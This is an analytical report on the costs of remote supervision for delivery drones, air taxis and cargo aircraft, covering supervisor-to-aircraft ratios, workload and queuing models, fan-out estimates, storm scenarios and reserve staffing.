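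Fortune's *ARK Invest is betting on underdog drone delivery company Manna* (2026) describes a confidential memo from the last quarter of 2025, according to which Zipline was burning more than $60 per order. Burn normally includes spending on engineers, factories and new sites, so one more delivery probably costs Zipline much less than $60. Rinaudo Cliffton told Sequoia Capital that in the summer of 2026 the full cost of a delivery was just falling below that of using a car, but he didn't give a figure for home delivery in the United States.

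In an interview, Rinaudo Cliffton gave a cost per delivery for Zipline's long-range flights abroad, which mostly carry medical supplies. It was $300 when the service began in Rwanda in 2016, $120 in 2017, $75 in 2018 and $12 by 2026. Zipline had signed a contract to serve 21 hospitals but reached only one in the first nine months, so much of the $300 must have been the fixed cost of a distribution centre making very few deliveries. Rinaudo Cliffton called a 1:1 ratio of operators to aircraft "not great for unit economics", but the interview includes no breakdown showing how much of the later fall in cost came from supervision.

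Manna offers the best check on McKinsey's model because its remote pilots can already work at 1:20. Sacra estimates that Manna's cost is about $4 per flight and could fall to $1 at scale. The $4 estimate is at least twice McKinsey's $1.50 to $2 for the same ratio. Healy has been aiming for $1 for years. About three years after starting Manna, he predicted a "fully loaded" cost of about that much in an interview for FreightWaves' *DroneWaves*.

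A higher ratio alone can't cut Manna's cost per delivery from $4 to $1. According to Fortune, each drone makes eight deliveries an hour and spends less than a minute on the ground between flights. Each flight therefore lasts about six and a half minutes. At $6.50 per flight hour, the figure from the earlier example at 1:20, supervision costs about 70 cents per delivery. Without that cost, a delivery would be about $3.30. Most of the $3 reduction has to come from spending less on ground staff, aircraft and overheads, or from spreading those costs over more orders.

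Sources disagree on whether any drone delivery company makes money yet. Fortune reports that Manna is the only one of the four main companies to earn a profit on every flight, though those profits may not cover the cost of running the company. Amit Regev, the head of Flytrex, told The Infinite Loop by Nebius (*Drone delivery sees AI take to the skies*, 2026) that "nobody's solved the economics yet" of delivering a burrito for $5. Regev competes with Manna, so neither view is neutral.

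Prices don't establish what a drone delivery costs to provide, because Amazon can subsidise deliveries to win customers and Zipline's partners may be paying for speed. Amazon once charged its Prime members $9.99 per drone delivery, but Fortune reported in 2026 that they paid $2.99, or nothing if they spent at least $50. Zipline charges its business partners $14 to $20 per delivery, according to Sacra, and customers pay another $2.99 to $6.

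### How busy the drones are

The models also assume that each drone makes many more deliveries a day than drones seem to make at present. Live in the Future, relying on another publication's analysis, gives an industry average of three to eight. Manna's base in Blanchardstown probably exceeds that. Its peak of just over 50 deliveries an hour implies about seven drones, so 82 deliveries a day would be about 12 per drone.

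| Source | Deliveries per drone per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | 79, on 47 flights | Model of Seoul with one hub |
| Zipline | 50 | Plan for 20,000 drones |
| Keeney | 30 | Assumption |
| Manna, Blanchardstown | About 12 | Estimate from reported deliveries |
| Live in the Future | 3–8 | Reported industry average |

Amazon's sites also appear to have plenty of spare capacity. The company has asked for permission to make up to 1,000 flights a day from each of six planned sites in Florida, according to the FAA's *AMZ TPA Draft EA Appendix G*. EMARKETER's *Amazon plans sixfold expansion of Prime Air drone delivery* reported in August 2026 that Amazon had 11 sites and had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages that year. A total of 500,000 would mean each site averaged about 200 a day, or somewhat more if some sites opened during the year.

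Idle drones are a problem mainly when they are expensive. A $146,000 drone that lasts five years costs $80 a day, which is $10 per delivery at eight deliveries a day and $1.60 at 50. The drones in the Seoul model cost about $2,500 each, and at eight deliveries a day they would add only 17 cents. Supervision at 1:20 costs $1.63 per delivery in the earlier example, so whether the aircraft or its supervision costs more can depend on the aircraft's price.

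Supervision was almost certainly the largest cost when every drone needed its own pilot. When one supervisor can oversee 20 drones, it probably isn't, as long as a reasonable number of them are in the air. Ground labour then costs about as much as supervision or more, and aircraft and overheads may cost more than either. These are estimates, because none of the companies' figures separate supervision from other costs. The exception is a quiet site with its own supervisor. At 82 deliveries a day, staffing the supervisor's desk for 12 hours at $65 an hour adds $9.51 to each delivery, whether the permit allows 20 drones or 100.

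## What a shared supervisor saves on an air taxi or cargo plane

Nobody sits in a delivery drone, so supervision affects its cost only through wages. A pilot aboard an air taxi also takes up a seat that a paying passenger could use. Removing the pilot frees that seat even if each aircraft still has its own remote supervisor (a 1:1 ratio). Only the wage savings depend on the ratio. Cost models often combine the two benefits, which makes the ratio look more valuable than it is.

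### The freed seat and the shared wage

Suppose a five-seat air taxi costs $600 per flight hour to run before crew pay. One pilot or supervisor per aircraft adds $130, as in the drone example. If a pilot takes one seat, the company can sell the other four.

| Arrangement | Seats for sale | Crew cost per flight hour | Total per flight hour | Cost per passenger seat-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot aboard | 4 | $130 | $730 | $182.50 |
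| Remote, 1:1 | 5 | $130 | $730 | $146 |
| Remote, 1:3 | 5 | $43 | $643 | $129 |
| Remote, 1:10 | 5 | $13 | $613 | $123 |
| No supervisor | 5 | $0 | $600 | $120 |

Freeing the pilot's seat by using a remote supervisor at 1:1 saves $36.50 per seat-hour. Moving from 1:1 to 1:3 saves another $17, and removing the supervisor entirely saves less than $9 more. A pilot aboard probably costs more than $130 once paid waiting time is included, but a remote supervisor can avoid that waiting even at 1:1, so it doesn't strengthen the case for a higher ratio.

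Other inputs could make the ratio worth more than the seat. If C is the other costs per flight hour, P the crew cost at one person per aircraft and s the number of passenger seats with a pilot aboard, the savings per seat-hour are:

Freed seat = (C + P) / (s(s + 1))

Ratio of 1:N = P(1 − 1/N) / (s + 1)

The ratio saves more when the crew's share of the total cost, P/(C + P), is above 1/(s(1 − 1/N)). For an aircraft with four passenger seats at 1:3, that means a share above 37.5%, or a crew cost of more than $360 per flight hour on top of the $600 in other costs. Even with no supervisor, the original crew cost would have to be more than $200 per flight hour.

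The supervision ratio also matters more relative to the freed seat on larger aircraft, because one extra seat makes less difference when there are already many. At the example's costs, a 1:3 ratio would save more than the freed seat does on an aircraft with nine or more passenger seats, although one that size would cost more than $600 an hour to run.

The freed seat is also worth nothing if it stays empty, so it is of little use to a company that can't fill the four it already has. Suppose the piloted aircraft carries three passengers on average, at a cost of $243 each per flight hour. If removing the pilot attracts no extra passengers, the cost per passenger at 1:1 is still $243, and only a higher ratio lowers it. The company would have to fill the freed seat on about 36% of flights to save as much per passenger as it would by moving from 1:1 to 1:3.

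### What it takes to double the cost

McKinsey estimated that a piloted flight could cost up to twice as much per seat-kilometre as an autonomous one, compared with 1.52 times as much as an aircraft without a supervisor in the example. The conditions needed to reach a factor of two depend heavily on the size of the aircraft, and McKinsey expected most air taxis to seat two to six passengers.

| Passenger seats with a pilot aboard | Crew share of total cost needed for a factor of two | Crew cost needed, with $600 of other costs |
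|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | $0 |
| 2 | 25% | $200 |
| 4 | 37.5% | $360 |
| 6 | 42% | $429 |

These figures assume that the autonomous aircraft needs no supervisor. If one supervisor were needed for every ten four-passenger aircraft, the initial crew cost would have to be $429 per flight hour to give a factor of two. With one supervisor for every three aircraft, it would have to be $771, more than all other costs combined.

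Published estimates put the pilot's share of operating cost at about a quarter. In 2019 Uber, which then planned an air taxi service, aimed for an operating cost of about $700 per flight hour. *Here's why Uber thinks eVTOL air taxis will be affordable* (Head, 2019) reported that Uber expected to need 3.1 pilots per aircraft at $110,000 a year each. At 2,000 flight hours a year, that comes to $170.50 per flight hour, or 24% of the target. eVTOL Insights' *eVTOL Operational Costs And Profit* quotes an estimate from the air taxi developer Joby of 86 cents per seat-mile, including 22 cents, or 26%, for the pilot. It also cites an analysis by Bjorn Fehrm of Leeham News that puts the pilot's share at 23%. If an aircraft has four passenger seats and an autonomous version can also sell the pilot's seat, these shares imply that a piloted flight costs 1.6 to 1.7 times as much per passenger seat as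 an autonomous one. The ratio comes close to two only if the aircraft has two passenger seats.

Removing the onboard pilot can halve the cost per passenger mile of the smallest air taxis, even if each remote supervisor handles only one aircraft. Roland Berger's *Advanced Air Mobility on the runway to commercialization*, a 2024 study with the German Aerospace Center, models three routes from Hamburg. On the shortest, an aircraft with room for a pilot and one passenger flies 7.5 miles across the city at $25 to $52 per passenger mile. Replacing the pilot with a remote one makes room for a second passenger and lowers this to $13 to $26. The estimate divides the same total cost between two passengers, so it includes no saving on wages.

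The same study estimates that an airport shuttle with four passenger seats, carrying three passengers on average, would cost $7.70 to $16.40 per passenger mile, including overheads and profit. If a fifth seat were filled as often as the other four, that would fall by 20%, to between $6.20 and $13.10. This is still well above the $1 to $4 that Roland Berger found in manufacturers' own forecasts, although the study uses a short route and expects longer ones to cost less per mile.

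Santha, Woods and Streeting, in *Advanced Air Mobility*, a 2021 analysis for the consultancy L.E.K., list the extra seat and lower labour cost as advantages of remote piloting. They forecast that the cost per passenger-kilometre would fall by more than two thirds between 2025 and 2040, but removing the pilot can't account for most of that fall. In the example, removing the pilot and then the supervisor cuts the cost per seat by only 34%. To reach two thirds, the other $600 of cost would also have to halve. They also expect cheaper aircraft, more seats and busier schedules, so their forecast is little help in estimating what supervision is worth.

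### Batteries, landing fees and hours in the air

Sceptics argue that the crew is not the main obstacle to cheap air taxis. In Fehrm's analysis, the pilot accounts for 23% of the cost of a 30-minute flight, less than replacing batteries (32%) or using the heliport, airport and airspace (25%). Electricity is only 2%, but each aircraft would wear out more than five batteries a year.

Roland Berger's model of an airport shuttle adds 25% to direct costs for overheads and then 13% for profit, so every dollar of direct cost adds $1.41 to ticket revenue. At $130 per flight hour, a pilot on the shuttle's 12-minute flight would account for about $12 of each passenger's ticket. Sharing one supervisor among three aircraft would save about $8 of that.

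| Change, for the airport shuttle | Effect on each ticket |
|---|---|
| Sharing a supervisor at 1:3 instead of 1:1 | About −$8 |
| Landing fee of $100 per flight instead of $25 | +$35 |
| Batteries at $1,000 per kWh that last 1,000 flights, instead of $250 and 2,000 flights | +$57 |

*Future Pathways for eVTOLs* (2024), a study of designs for electric aircraft that take off vertically, finds that some designs could cut battery costs by up to 95% and operating costs by up to 54%. But these aircraft take longer to charge and make fewer flights, which limits their revenue.

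The number of hours each aircraft flies may matter most. A price estimate reported by AIN (2021) assumed 25 flights and ten flight hours a day, with 4.5 of six passenger seats filled. Roland Berger's airport shuttle makes 20 flights of 12 minutes, or four hours a day. Over 330 days a year, the first schedule adds up to 3,300 flight hours and the second to 1,320. Santha and colleagues thought a five-seater could initially cost more than $4 million and last about eight years. Even without interest, a $4 million aircraft with that lifespan would cost $152 per flight hour on the busier schedule and $379 on the quieter one. The $227 difference is more than the entire crew cost in the example.

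Uber's figures for a helicopter show the same effect. Increasing its flight time from 700 to 2,000 hours a year would reduce its cost from $1,831 to $1,253 per flight hour, a saving more than three times the $170.50 that Uber allowed for a pilot. But an aircraft can't easily be both busy and available whenever a customer wants it. *Flying* magazine raises this objection to on-demand air taxis, which would cost $1 million to more than $3 million each.

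The Air Current's *The daunting economics of taking an air taxi to work* (2022) calculates that a 24-mile commute at Joby's target of $3 per seat-mile would cost $36,000 a year. It cites a Virginia Tech study that found demand at that price for at most a few thousand round trips a day in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 0.05% of the region's commuting. In the example, the freed seat and the ratio together could cut the cost by at most 34%, which would bring the commute to about $23,700 a year. The Air Current puts the cost of owning and running a car at under $10,000.

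The sceptics are probably right about the early years, when batteries are expensive and aircraft fly few hours. Their argument weakens if the industry solves those problems. If the other costs halved to $300 while the supervisor still cost $130 at 1:1, moving to 1:3 would cut the total by 20% instead of 12%.

### The pilots the industry expected to need

Using fewer pilots would reduce recruitment and training as well as wages. During the COVID-19 pandemic, McKinsey forecast that air taxis could need about 60,000 pilots by 2028, equal to 17% of the commercial pilots working in 2018. It estimated that training them would cost $4 billion to $6 billion, or about $67,000 to $100,000 each, and take 12 to 24 months. If the company paid for it, training would add $21 to $31 per flight hour, spread over a five-year career at Uber's planned flying hours.

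If pilots had to pay for their own training, many might not apply. McKinsey assumed starting pay of $40,000 to $60,000 and warned that someone who spent five years as an air taxi pilot could end up worse off than if they had never trained. The companies made recruitment harder by saying publicly that they intended to automate the job.

A higher ratio would ease this shortage even where it saves little money. If supervisors worked as many hours as pilots fly, a service that needed 60,000 pilots would need 20,000 supervisors at 1:3 and 6,000 at 1:10. Supervisors might also be easier to recruit, since they could all work in one city.

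The demand that McKinsey forecast has not appeared, and the industry now looks very unlikely to need 60,000 pilots by 2028. Roland Berger counted about 10,000 orders for electric vertical take-off aircraft at the end of 2023, most of them conditional. Even if manufacturers had delivered every one, the fleet would have needed only about 31,000 pilots at Uber's ratio of 3.1 per aircraft. Archer, one of the leading developers, has spent two years preparing to launch a service in the United Arab Emirates and has had little revenue, according to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026). For now, a lack of certified aircraft limits the industry more than a lack of pilots, though that could change if production increases sharply.

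### Why Wisk plans for three aircraft per supervisor

Wisk, which Archer bought from Boeing on 1 December 2026, is designing its air taxi to fly without a pilot from the start. In Aviation Week's *Wisk Aero Exec Describes Autonomy First Approach*, Jonathan Lovegren, the company's head of autonomy, describes a plan for one supervisor to oversee three aircraft when the service begins, and later five, eight, and ten or more. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight*, which covers a 2026 simulation with NASA, reports that Wisk considers the 1:3 ratio essential to making the service affordable.

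The number of seats helps to explain why. According to Aerospace America, Wisk's aircraft has four passenger seats and no space for a pilot. Joby's piloted air taxi also carries four passengers. Wisk has in effect used the pilot's space to make its aircraft smaller, which should make it lighter and cheaper, but it has no extra ticket to sell. If its other costs were the same as a piloted rival's, a flight at 1:1 would cost the same per passenger. In the example, both would cost $182.50 per seat-hour, and 1:3 would reduce Wisk's cost to $161. Wisk's main way to save on crew is therefore to have each supervisor oversee more aircraft.

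A 1:3 ratio probably wouldn't decide whether passengers can afford to fly. Wisk's price target is $3 per passenger mile, and its aircraft cruises at up to 120 knots, or 138 miles per hour, according to Viodi's *Whisk Over the Traffic Jams & Beyond*. At that speed, four seats provide 552 seat-miles per flight hour. Moving from 1:1 to 1:3 saves $87 per flight hour in the example, or 16 cents per seat-mile, about 5% of the target price. If supervisors cost $105 an hour with benefits, the top of the range for Reliable Robotics' pilots, the saving would be 33 cents, or 11%. A saving of that size could decide whether the service makes a profit, but it wouldn't make an expensive service cheap. Going from 1:3 to 1:10 would save another 5 cents per seat-mile at the lower wage and 12 cents at the higher one.

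The example's use rate of 0.5 seems about right for this kind of service. According to Viodi, a typical flight covers 30 to 60 nautical miles and charging takes 15 minutes. At full cruising speed, the aircraft would fly for 15 to 30 minutes and then charge for 15, so it would be in the air for half to two thirds of the time at best. A supervisor assigned to the same three aircraft would have only 1.5 to two in flight on average.

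Wisk's other reason for leaving out the pilot is the cost of removing one later. Lovegren argues that companies starting with piloted aircraft will have to design and certify a new aircraft to do so. Wisk's then chief executive, Gary Gysin, put the cost of bringing a new aircraft to market at about $2 billion in Roland Berger's *Urban Air Mobility* (2021). In the example, switching from a piloted five-seater to one supervised at 1:3 is worth $269 per flight hour if all five seats sell, about two thirds of it from selling the pilot's seat. At 2,000 hours a year, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would recover $2 billion in just under four years. A fleet of 100 would take 37 years, so a second design makes sense only for a company that has already grown large. Until it switches, that company could earn money from piloted flights, while Wisk has to wait for regulators to accept a passenger aircraft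 with no pilot.

### Cargo planes, where no seat is freed

Taking the pilot out of a cargo plane frees a little space and weight but no passenger seat to sell, so almost all of the saving has to come from labour or from flying the aircraft more. The table compares the air taxi with a single-pilot cargo plane that also has $600 of other costs per flight hour. One column uses the same $130 crew cost, and the other uses $260. The higher figure is what a $100-an-hour remote pilot would cost with the earlier staffing factor and use rate, and it is close to the FAA's $247 for a turboprop pilot.

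| Arrangement | Air taxi, saving per passenger seat | Cargo plane, crew at $130 | Cargo plane, crew at $260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote, 1:1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Remote, 1:3 | 29% | 12% | 20% |
| Remote, 1:10 | 33% | 16% | 27% |
| No supervisor | 34% | 18% | 30% |

The air taxi achieves more than half of its possible saving at 1:1, while the cargo plane saves nothing until each supervisor handles more than one aircraft. A cargo company therefore has a stronger reason to insist on at least 1:3, even though its total saving is smaller.

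*Automated Air Cargo Operations Market Research and Forecast* (Andrews, Lara and colleagues, 2021) used more than 30 interviews and a model of the US cargo fleet to examine where automation would pay. It found the best case in regional aircraft that carry one to ten tons for up to 1,000 nautical miles, such as the Cessna Caravan. Pilots make up a larger share of the cost on these aircraft than on big freighters. Low pay and unattractive working conditions also lead to high pilot turnover and shortages.

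Regional pilots often wait at small airports for the next connection, time that a remote pilot could spend flying another aircraft. Andrews and colleagues estimate that automation would reduce the number of pilots per aircraft from 1.5 to 0.5 and then to 0.2. If the 0.5 refers to remote piloting at 1:1, as their stages of automation suggest, about three quarters of the reduction comes before anyone supervises two aircraft at once. The table excludes this earlier saving because it uses the same cost for onboard and remote pilots.

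The last step, from 0.5 to 0.2 pilots per aircraft, doesn't require a very high ratio either. If one pilot can serve two aircraft by handling them in turn, a supervisor who serves five would have about 2.5 in the air on average. A limit of 1:3 is enough if the supervisor's three slots are nearly always full, and a limit of 1:5 is enough if half the slots are full on average.

Flying each aircraft more could save as much as sharing the supervisor. Andrews and colleagues ran scenarios in which automation let each regional aircraft fly 50% or 100% more. After 20 years, the fleet was 14% or 29% smaller, respectively, than at the start, while without the extra flying it grew by 15%. If half of the example's $600 is fixed, 50% more flying would save $100 per flight hour, compared with $87 for going from 1:1 to 1:3 at the lower crew cost. But these scenarios assume the extra flying, and removing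 the pilot won't help an aircraft fly more if it waits all day for parcels that aren't ready until evening.

Large freighters offer smaller savings because, on long flights, pilots are a small part of total cost and spend less of their time waiting between flights. Andrews and colleagues expected automation to reduce a long-haul crew from three to two and saw no business case for removing pilots within 20 years. The equipment would also be expensive, because manufacturers might sell only about 100 retrofit kits for each type of aircraft.

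Light cargo aircraft carrying up to a ton over less than 250 nautical miles would depend on automation from the start, since pilots would be their largest cost. The market barely exists, so its size is mostly guesswork. In Andrews and colleagues' model, the fleet reaches 2,650 aircraft after 20 years if 5% of suitable truck freight moves to the air, and four times as many if 20% does.

For regional aircraft, their main forecast was that regulators would approve remote piloting in 2026 and services would start in 2027. Remote supervision would follow in 2029, at first with one supervisor per aircraft and later with one for several. Progress so far suggests that these dates were too early. According to NASA, Reliable Robotics has flown a Cessna 208 from a control centre more than 50 miles away, but with a safety pilot aboard. Flying magazine reports that the company is still working towards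 certification and that its demonstration flights for NASA will test what happens when communications fail or satellite navigation degrades. As long as a safety pilot has to be aboard, a remote pilot is an additional cost.

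## What limits the ratio a company can staff for

Each additional aircraft assigned to a supervisor lowers the labour cost per flight hour, but only while the supervisor can still attend to all of them. That limit depends on how often an aircraft needs help and how long each problem takes to solve.

### How busy the supervisor is

If each aircraft needs help r times per flight hour and each intervention takes s minutes, a supervisor with N aircraft in the air is busy for this share of the time:

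Busy share = N × r × s / 60

Suppose a drone needs help once every two flight hours (r = 0.5) and each intervention takes two minutes (s = 2). Each drone then needs one minute of the supervisor's attention per flight hour. The supervisor is busy 33% of the time at 1:20, 83% at 1:50 and 100% at 1:60.

The practical limit is lower. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, an operator passes that threshold with more than 42 drones.

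Queues are one reason. When two drones need help at once, one of them has to wait. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, use a standard model in which requests arrive at random and vary in length. It gives the average wait as:

Average wait = s × busy share / (1 − busy share)

| Drones in the air | Busy share | Average wait for help |
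|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 24 seconds |
| 20 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 42 | 70% | 4 minutes 40 seconds |
| 50 | 83% | 10 minutes |

Raising the number of drones per supervisor from 20 to 50 multiplies the supervisor's work by 2.5 and the average wait for a supervisor by ten, to ten minutes. That is longer than Wing's longest outbound flight. If four supervisors shared 200 drones, the average wait would drop to two minutes, though each supervisor would still be busy 83% of the time.

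Too little work can also be a problem. Saephan and Sadler cite research in which performance fell when people were busy less than 40% of the time. The supervisor in the example is busy less than that even with all 20 drones in the air.

Saephan and Sadler also timed radio calls from a simulation in which pilots supervised four or twelve air taxis between San José and San Francisco. A northbound flight needed seven calls to air traffic control, which took about 93 seconds in total when the pilot had twelve aircraft. If the flight lasts 20 minutes, the calls take 4.6 minutes per flight hour. Radio calls alone would then keep a supervisor busy 23% of the time at 1:3, 70% at 1:9 and 93% at 1:12. Wisk's plan to start at 1:3 leaves plenty of time for these calls, but its later goal of ten or more aircraft per supervisor probably depends on replacing most of them.

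For most services, outsiders can't check r or s. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components*, a review of about 100 papers for the FAA, found little research on controlling several drones through all phases of flight. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven driverless car companies a US senator questioned would disclose how often their remote staff step in.

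Waymo's staffing suggests that a low average need for help can be a poor guide to how many cars one person can support. At the rate used in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, five minutes of help every 397 hours, one person could support more than 3,000 cars and be busy 70% of the time. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 people on duty for 3,000 cars, or 43 cars each. The cars drive over four million miles a week. If they average 20 miles per hour, about 17 per person are moving at any moment. Either the cars need help far more often than estimated, or Waymo staffs for periods much busier than average.

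### Fan-out, an older estimate from robotics

Robotics researchers had already tried to work out how many machines one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number the fan-out:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. The "+ 1" is the robot that has the person's attention while the others work alone.

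A drone in the example flies for 118 minutes without help and then needs two minutes of attention, which gives a fan-out of 60. The busy share also reaches 100% at 60 drones, because each drone needs an average of one minute of attention per hour. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit, and a company that staffed to it would leave its supervisors no slack.

Experiments show that even this ceiling is usually too high. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they got stuck. Real users stepped in sooner, because they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get around an obstacle. Olsen and Wood also divided interaction time into choosing which robot to help, remembering what it was doing, solving the problem and giving the command. They expected choosing and remembering to take longer with more robots. If s rose from two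 minutes to three at 1:40, the supervisor in the drone example would be busy 100% of the time instead of 67%.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long a person thinks it can. In the study, the two most common formulas for fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, both overestimated it. The further people's estimates were from what the robots could do, the further actual fan-out fell below its maximum. Better software may therefore do little to raise a drone company's ratio until supervisors learn how far to trust the software.

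Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula for the time an aircraft spends waiting:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Two minutes of waiting per intervention would cut the fan-out in the drone example from 60 to about 30. Aircraft wait partly because the supervisor is busy with others and partly because the supervisor hasn't noticed that they need help.

In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military aircraft and had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%. The drop was smallest when the software acted by itself unless the person stopped it within 30 seconds. The same percentages would reduce the 60 drones in the example to between 20 and 38. These numbers are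 rough, because only three people tested each level of automation and the mission was very unlike parcel delivery. But they suggest that alerting the supervisor quickly may matter more than shortening each intervention.

### When every aircraft needs help at once

All these formulas use averages, and most assume that aircraft have problems independently, but bad weather can affect many aircraft at once. If a storm reaches 20 drones at the same time and each needs two minutes of attention, the last one waits 38 minutes, probably longer than its battery lasts. Yet if this happened once a week at a desk staffed for 12 hours a day, it would raise the average share of time the supervisor is busy by less than one percentage point.

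Two problems at once can roughly double the time a pilot takes to respond. In *Multi-UAS HITL*, Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018) had pilots supervise up to five simulated large drones. When another aircraft came too close to a drone the pilot wasn't looking at, the pilot took 14 to 16 seconds to redirect it. If a second drone had the same problem at the same time, the response time rose to 28 to 30 seconds, with little difference between supervising three drones and five.

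A drone light show in Melbourne in July 2023 went wrong much faster than anyone could respond. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the 500 drones met winds more than twice their published limit. Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 were reporting errors, and within about two minutes more than 400 were. The pilot ordered the swarm to hold its position and tried to bring back the worst-affected drones individually, but 427 ended up in the harbour. The pilot's screen showed the wind speed, but the pilot didn't know the reading was there and the software gave no warning.

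The company now uses two approved pilots at every show and sends up single drones beforehand to test the wind. The test flights will probably help more, since two pilots couldn't have rescued 400 drones one at a time either.

Driverless cars had a similar problem during a power cut in San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and had the cars pull over and park. It then began changing the software so that cars would have more information about power cuts and could proceed more decisively.

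Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, work out how many remote operators a fleet needs when requests arrive in batches. Larger batches are harder to staff for than more frequent ones, even when the average workload is the same. For example, if there are enough operators that no drone waits, and storms that affect 20 drones come twice as often, the standard deviation of the number of drones getting help at any moment rises by about 40%. If storms come at the original rate but affect 40 drones each, it nearly doubles. At a higher ratio, the same storm affects more aircraft per supervisor.

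### What a reserve costs

A company can prepare for such moments by keeping extra supervisors on duty. The m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025) describes how NASA's Langley Research Center plans to hand over aircraft so that one person can concentrate on the aircraft in trouble. This works only if a colleague has time to take on more.

One reserve supervisor for every four desks raises the staffing factor from 1.3 to 1.625 and labour costs by 25%. At 1:20, that adds about $1.60 per flight hour, or 41 cents per delivery, so the company pays as much for supervision as it would at 1:16 without a reserve. Leaving more places empty, by lowering the use rate from 0.5 to 0.4, also adds 25%. For a company with only one desk, a single reserve doubles the cost from $6.50 to $13 per flight hour, the same as at 1:10 without a reserve.

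A reserve of this size can deal with a few lost links, but it makes little difference in a storm. At 1:20, four supervisors with full loads oversee 80 drones in flight. A fifth person reduces the load to 16 drones each, and the last drone still waits 30 minutes for attention. To attend to all 80 within six minutes, the company would need 27 people on duty, at about $44 per flight hour, which is almost exactly what supervision costs at 1:3. A company can therefore operate cheaply at 1:20 only if the drones can get through a storm without individual help.

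A shared control room lets supervisors in charge of one city help with a storm in another. It offers less protection against a software fault or network failure, which could affect every city at once. Extra people also need clear roles. Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told the working group's meeting that adding a second operator had caused confusion in some operations where roles were poorly defined. He also said that European limits depend on the expected workload, including contingencies, and that 1:4 is typical, with 1:10 for some operations beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

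The alternative is to let the automation land the whole fleet, at the risk of losing aircraft. Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour* describes a 2026 show at which a change in radio frequency made it harder for the drones to fix their positions, and some began emergency landings automatically. The show's operator said that no drones had left the safety area, which was over water and kept clear of spectators. A delivery drone over a suburb would need the location of a safe landing site and enough battery to reach it.

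### Buying a higher ratio with automation

Better software and sensors can raise the limit by reducing how often an aircraft needs help or how long each intervention takes. Halving either allows about twice as many aircraft per supervisor. The table shows the savings when a supervisor with the maximum number of aircraft is busy at most 70% of the time. It uses the same wage, staffing factor and use rate as before, without a reserve.

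| Attention per drone per flight hour | Highest ratio | Labour cost per flight hour | Yearly saving from the latest halving, at 500,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 1:5 | $26.00 | – |
| 4 minutes | 1:10 | $13.00 | $6.5 million |
| 2 minutes | 1:21 | $6.19 | $3.4 million |
| 1 minute | 1:42 | $3.10 | $1.5 million |
| 30 seconds | 1:84 | $1.55 | $0.8 million |

An improvement breaks even when:

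Yearly flight hours × saving per flight hour = yearly cost of automation

The yearly cost includes upkeep and a share of what the company spent on development, equipment and certification. If halving operator attention costs $2 million a year, cutting it from four minutes to two easily pays off at 500,000 flight hours a year, but cutting it from two minutes to one loses money until the company flies about 650,000 hours a year. Each halving will probably also cost more than the one before, because engineers tend to fix the common, simple problems first, leaving the rare ones.

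Engineering also takes up some of the saved labour. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot may work alone for long periods only because its designers keep reprogramming it, and count that effort as interaction too.

More traffic helps pay for software but not for sensors, because every additional drone needs its own. A drone that flies 1,500 hours a year saves about $4,600 in labour when the ratio goes from 1:21 to 1:42. If the extra sensors cost more than that per drone each year, the saving won't cover them, however large the fleet. For an air taxi, the labour saving can cover much more expensive equipment. Going from 1:3 to 1:10 saves about $30 per flight hour in the example, or $61,000 a year for an aircraft that flies 2,000 hours.

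Automation that can land a fleet safely can also save money without changing the ratio, because the company may need fewer people in reserve. At 1:20 and 500,000 flight hours, having one fewer reserve for every four desks would save about $800,000 a year.

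## How the saving becomes pressure for higher ratios

Uber and Zipline hope to make one million drone deliveries a day by the end of 2029, as Daleo reports in *Uber's Drone Delivery Bet* (2026). If each flight lasts 15 minutes and they spread the flights evenly over a 12-hour day, about 20,800 drones will be in the air at any moment. They would need 20,800 supervisors on duty at a ratio of 1:1, about 1,040 at 1:20 and 417 at 1:50, so a company that promises this volume is in effect promising a high ratio too.

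### From a cost forecast to a request for approval

The pressure starts with forecasts of how cheap a delivery could become. Keeney's estimate of 88 cents, written for the investment firm ARK, assumed 10 to 12 drones per operator on duty, and McKinsey's estimate of $1.50 to $2 assumes 20. ARK has since backed Manna, which is aiming for $1 per delivery. A company that raises money by promising such a price has much less freedom to choose a low ratio later. With Manna's short flights, supervision at 1:20 costs about 70 cents per delivery in the earlier example, which leaves 30 cents of the $1 for loading, maintenance, batteries, aircraft and overheads. At 1:50, supervision costs 28 cents and leaves 72 cents.

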